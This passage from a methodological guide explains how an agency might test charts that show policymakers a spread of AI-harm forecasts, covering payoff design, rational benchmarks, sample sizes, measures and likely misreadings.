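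Whether officials will cling to their first beliefs about AI depends on how firmly they hold them. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expected AI systems with roughly human-level general abilities within a few years and were very confident that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. People who hold such views may respond to a new forecast as the negotiators in Paris did. A transport or health minister who has never thought about the question may respond more like the newcomers at Harvard and adopt the first figure an adviser shows them.

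The finding about dots is the hardest to apply to AI forecasts. The Paris result is mildly encouraging for the similar display suggested earlier for a rare risk, which has one labelled dot per forecaster. But the climate models were all estimating the same physical response to the same emissions, and a policymaker could see where the 30 dots clustered. Five dots spread from 0.2% to 10% have no obvious centre, so an official could pick the one that suits them, as people did with values inside a range in the studies by Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues. The labels would at least let a colleague see whose forecast the official had chosen and ask why.

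## Testing a display before it is used

No published experiment has compared formats for showing officials forecasts of AI harm, so an agency has to test a display before using it. Results from other topics are only a rough guide. Kale (2025) argues in *Toward a Logic of Generalization about Visualization as a Decision Aid* that a chart that helps with one decision may not help with another, because the available actions and how much people value each outcome can differ. For example, dotplots helped people decide when to catch a bus, but misjudging a safety measure can cost billions, while someone who misses a bus loses half an hour.

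The agency should first specify the decision and its payoffs, work out what a perfectly rational reader would choose, and pick the displays to compare. It should then recruit the intended readers, measure their responses, and analyse the results.

### The decision and its payoffs

Suppose an agency shows officials the same five forecasts as either a labelled bar or a row of dots, and asks whether they would adopt a safety measure. 55% of those who see the bar say yes, compared with 70% of those who see the dots. The agency has learned that the display affects choices, but it can't tell which group chose better because it never said what the measure would cost or how much damage a disaster would do. The officials had to guess, and Kale notes that people who are unsure of the payoffs tend to fall back on their usual choice.

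Hullman and colleagues describe a hypothetical study with a flawed design. People see election forecasts in one of three formats and say whether they would vote for their assigned candidate. They earn 25 cents if the candidate wins. The researchers find that people who saw an animated chart responded most to how close the race was, and conclude that animation leads to better voting decisions. But voting in this study costs nothing and doesn't affect the result, so no display can improve people's decisions because they earn the same whether or not they vote.

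To avoid this, the agency has to tell participants what they can choose, what might happen, how they will score in each case, and how the test generates the outcome. The last is hard for AI harm because nobody knows the true probability. The test therefore needs an invented world in which, for example, one of the five forecasters is right and each is equally likely to be. This test can show whether officials use a forecast well, but not whether the forecast is good.

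Officials may not be allowed to accept bonuses, but they still need to know the scoring rule. Researchers also have to judge answers by the same rule they used to reward them. Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions, and only 7 did this throughout.

### What a rational reader would choose

Suppose half the briefings in a test show a narrow panel of forecasts and half show a wide one. Every briefing describes a measure that costs $2 billion a year and halves the yearly risk of a $220 billion disaster.

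| Panel | Five forecasts of the yearly risk | Median | Mean | Gain from adopting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.6%, 0.8%, 1%, 1.2%, 1.4% | 1% | 1% | −$0.9 billion | Refuse |
| Wide | 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 3%, 10% | 1% | 2.94% | +$1.23 billion | Adopt |

A rational reader who knew all this but never looked at the display would adopt every time, gaining an average of $0.17 billion. One who looked would adopt only with the wide panel, gaining an average of $0.62 billion. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* calls the lower figure the rational baseline and the higher one the rational benchmark. The difference, $0.45 billion here, is the value of the information. If officials score below the baseline, their scores are no evidence that they learned anything useful from the display.

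A display that shows only the median can't show any difference between the two panels in this test, because both have a median of 1%. To test the effect of the drawing itself, the agency has to compare displays that contain the same five numbers.

The calculation can also show that participants have little incentive to read the display. In the paper's example, people decide whether to salt a car park. The average forecast is always 5°C, and only the spread varies. Salting needlessly loses 10 points, and failing to salt before a freeze loses 100. A rational participant averages −7.96 points without seeing the spread and −5.69 with it. If participants earn a dollar per decision, plus or minus a cent per point, reading the chart perfectly earns them only about 2 cents more per decision.

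The bus experiment by Fernandes and colleagues had a similar weakness. People earned 97% of the maximum with 50-dot plots, but *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* calculates that someone who ignored the charts and always left at the same well-chosen time would have earned 90% to 96%, depending on the payoffs. If an agency makes this calculation before recruiting participants, it can still change the briefings.

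### Displays and readers

The comparison should include a version without the range and a version that gives the range in a sentence, because the agency may not need the chart if a sentence works as well. *In Pursuit of Error* (Hullman, Qiao and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 86 evaluations of uncertainty displays and found that only a minority included such simple alternatives.

The participants should be the people who will use the display, including any staff who will summarise it for a minister. Kale points out that someone who passes evidence up or down an organisation may select it in order to persuade. The agency can test this by having one official summarise the display and another make choices using only the summary. It can then compare those choices with the ones made by officials who saw the display, to find out what was lost in the summary.

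The wind experiments by Fygenson and colleagues are a good model for the rest of the design. Participants had to pass comprehension checks before they started, and the researchers didn't show them the outcome of each choice, so they couldn't learn from it. Withholding outcomes suits tests of AI harm forecasts, because a real official would get almost no feedback about a rare disaster.

### How many people to recruit

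Suppose each official makes one choice, and the agency randomly assigns both the display and the panel. With the old display, 60% choose correctly, and the agency hopes a new one will raise this to 75%. An official who always gives the same answer would be right half the time.

The agency wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (the power of the test), and accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. For proportions p₁ and p₂ with an average of p̄, the number of people needed for each display is

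n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.75 and p̄ = 0.675, n is about 152 people per display, or 304 for two displays.

| People per display | Smallest rise from 60% that the test has an 80% chance of detecting |
|---|---|
| 15 | About 40 points, to nearly 100% |
| 72 | About 21 points |
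| 152 | 15 points |
| 356 | 10 points |

With 72 people per display, the test would miss a real 15-point improvement about half the time. An agency that read a failure to detect the improvement as "no difference" might reject the better display.

### When only thirty officials can take part

A test that splits thirty officials between two displays could detect only a very large difference. If each official uses both displays, the test can detect much smaller differences, because it compares each person's choices with one display to the same person's choices with the other. Suppose each official judges 12 briefings with each display, and the improvement varies between officials with a standard deviation of 15 points. A test with thirty officials would then have an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of about 13 points. This doesn't take long. Participants in two of the wind experiments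 made 24 choices each, and half of them finished the whole survey in under 14 minutes.

Seeing one display may affect how people read the next. An official who has just seen five dots may picture them inside a plain bar. The agency should therefore randomise the order, use new numbers each time, and check whether the officials' choices with their first display show the same pattern. The Paris climate experiment also usefully recorded each policymaker's estimates before and after the forecast.

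Interviews can find misreadings with even fewer people. The interviewer asks officials to think aloud as they choose, and then to explain what the ends of the bar mean. If a fifth of officials misread the bar, ten interviews have an 89% chance of including at least one of them. But ten interviews can't show that one display causes fewer misreadings than another. A sensible plan is to interview ten officials, fix whatever confused them, and run the comparison on the other twenty. That comparison could detect an improvement of about 16 points.

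Members of the public are easier to recruit than officials, and some evidence suggests that the two groups respond similarly. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, re-examined Kertzer's collection of experiments run on both the public and political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. Kertzer had found a significant difference between the groups' responses in only 19 of 162 comparisons. However, if an experiment has no effect on anyone, the groups will look alike even if they think differently. Guntermann and Lenz caution that firm conclusions may have to wait for more experiments in which the treatment has an effect or participants demonstrably take it in.

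Testing displays on the public is therefore a reasonable way to choose between them, but a poor way to estimate how many officials will choose correctly. Fygenson and colleagues tested the public rather than grid operators, and they similarly ask readers to rely mainly on the direction of the differences between their displays.

Participants simulated by AI language models are an even cheaper substitute. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and Sun (2026) argue that they are useful for exploration, but that a firm claim about people also requires human answers and a statistical correction for how the simulated answers differ from them. An agency might use a model to find badly worded questions first, but it would still need to test the display with the thirty officials.

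### What to measure

A display can be tested by measuring how accurately people read it or how good their decisions are when they use it, but neither measure captures everything. Most researchers have measured accuracy. In the studies that *In Pursuit of Error* reviewed, this was about ten times as common as measuring decision quality.

| Measure | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | "What was the highest forecast?" | Whether the official understood or used it |
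| Stated probability | "How likely is the disaster next year?" | Whether the official can turn a probability into a choice |
| Confidence | "How sure are you of your choice?" | Whether the choice is right |
| Choice | "Would you adopt the measure for $2 billion a year?" | The belief behind the choice |
| Change in choice | The same question with a new panel, or with the same panel drawn differently | Whether the original choice was right |

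A recall question can be too easy if people can answer it without considering the uncertainty. *Why Evaluating Uncertainty Visualization is Error Prone* (Hullman, 2016) gives the example of asking which of two buses will probably arrive first, which people can answer from the average times alone. A better question for the five forecasts is how many forecasters expect the measure to pay for itself. The answer is two for the wide panel and none for the narrow one, and people can't work it out from the median alone.

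A display can look worse than it is when it is judged by the probabilities people state after seeing it. In the experiment in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020), people decided whether to pay for a new player in a fantasy sports game. They also estimated how likely the team was to score more with the player than without. The displays that led to the least biased estimates were not the ones that led to the best decisions. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* reanalysed the results and found that people's choices were nearly as good as their information allowed. Their stated probabilities became much more useful after a correction for consistent errors, which showed that people had learned more from the charts than they could express as a probability.

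Confidence is even harder to interpret. People tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, and practice can raise their confidence without making them more accurate. The agency should therefore check whether officials are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. *In Pursuit of Error* covers 86 studies, only two of which explicitly took this difference into account.

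The agency learns more if, instead of a yes-or-no question, it asks, "What is the most you would pay for this measure each year?" With the wide panel, the right answer in the invented world is $3.2 billion. An official who says $1.1 billion has probably used the median, and one who says $11 billion has probably believed only the most worried forecaster. To encourage honest answers, a computer can then draw a random price and buy the measure at that price only if it is below the official's limit. The official then gains nothing by exaggerating.

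Prices also make it easy to see whether officials respond to the right things. Replacing the wide panel with the narrow one should lower the price from $3.2 billion to $1.1 billion, but redrawing the same panel as a list of numbers should not change it. This check is especially useful when nobody can observe the harm. *Communicating Uncertainty and Risk in Air Quality Maps* (2020) describes a study of pollution, whose effects are often hidden and slow, that also examined how people's answers changed rather than how their choices turned out.

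### Failures to look for

The agency should decide before the test which comparisons will count, because anyone who searches through enough results will find a difference by chance. Four failures are likely, and each has a recognisable sign.

| Failure | How to test for it | Result that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials read the band as a limit | Show the cybercrime forecast with a 50% band that ends at $93 billion, and ask how likely losses are to exceed that | Answers near zero, when the right answer is 25% |
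| Officials take the default setting as the forecast | Start the risk slider at 1% for half the officials and 2.94% for the rest, with all five forecasts visible to everyone | Prices near $1.1 billion in one group and $3.2 billion in the other |
| Officials use the note as a reason to do nothing | Add "The evidence is weak" to a briefing on a measure that pays for itself under every forecast | Fewer officials adopt the measure with the note than without it |
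| Officials ignore the range | Show the narrow and wide panels, which have the same median | The same choices and prices for both |

Testing the note requires a measure that is clearly worthwhile, such as the $200 million version of the earlier example, because at $2 billion doubt about the evidence might be a good reason to hesitate.

Waiting can be wise, so the agency can test officials with a case where it isn't, by adding the option to wait a year, at a stated cost, for a study that will identify the right forecaster. The study can't change the best choice about the $200 million measure, so officials who wait for it bear the cost of delay and gain nothing. If they wait only when the note is included, the note is causing the mistake.

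If officials ignore the range, a prominent mark at the centre of the display may be the cause, although adding averages had only a small effect in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*. The agency can check this by testing the display with and without the mark.

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two of the possible causes of a wrong choice, misreading the display and choosing badly after reading it correctly. If an official sees the wide panel, puts the risk at 1% and refuses the $2 billion measure, the display has probably failed to convey the high forecasts and needs to be redrawn. If another official puts the risk at 2.9% and still refuses, redrawing the display won't help, and that official needs to see the break-even risk of 1.8% printed beside the forecast.
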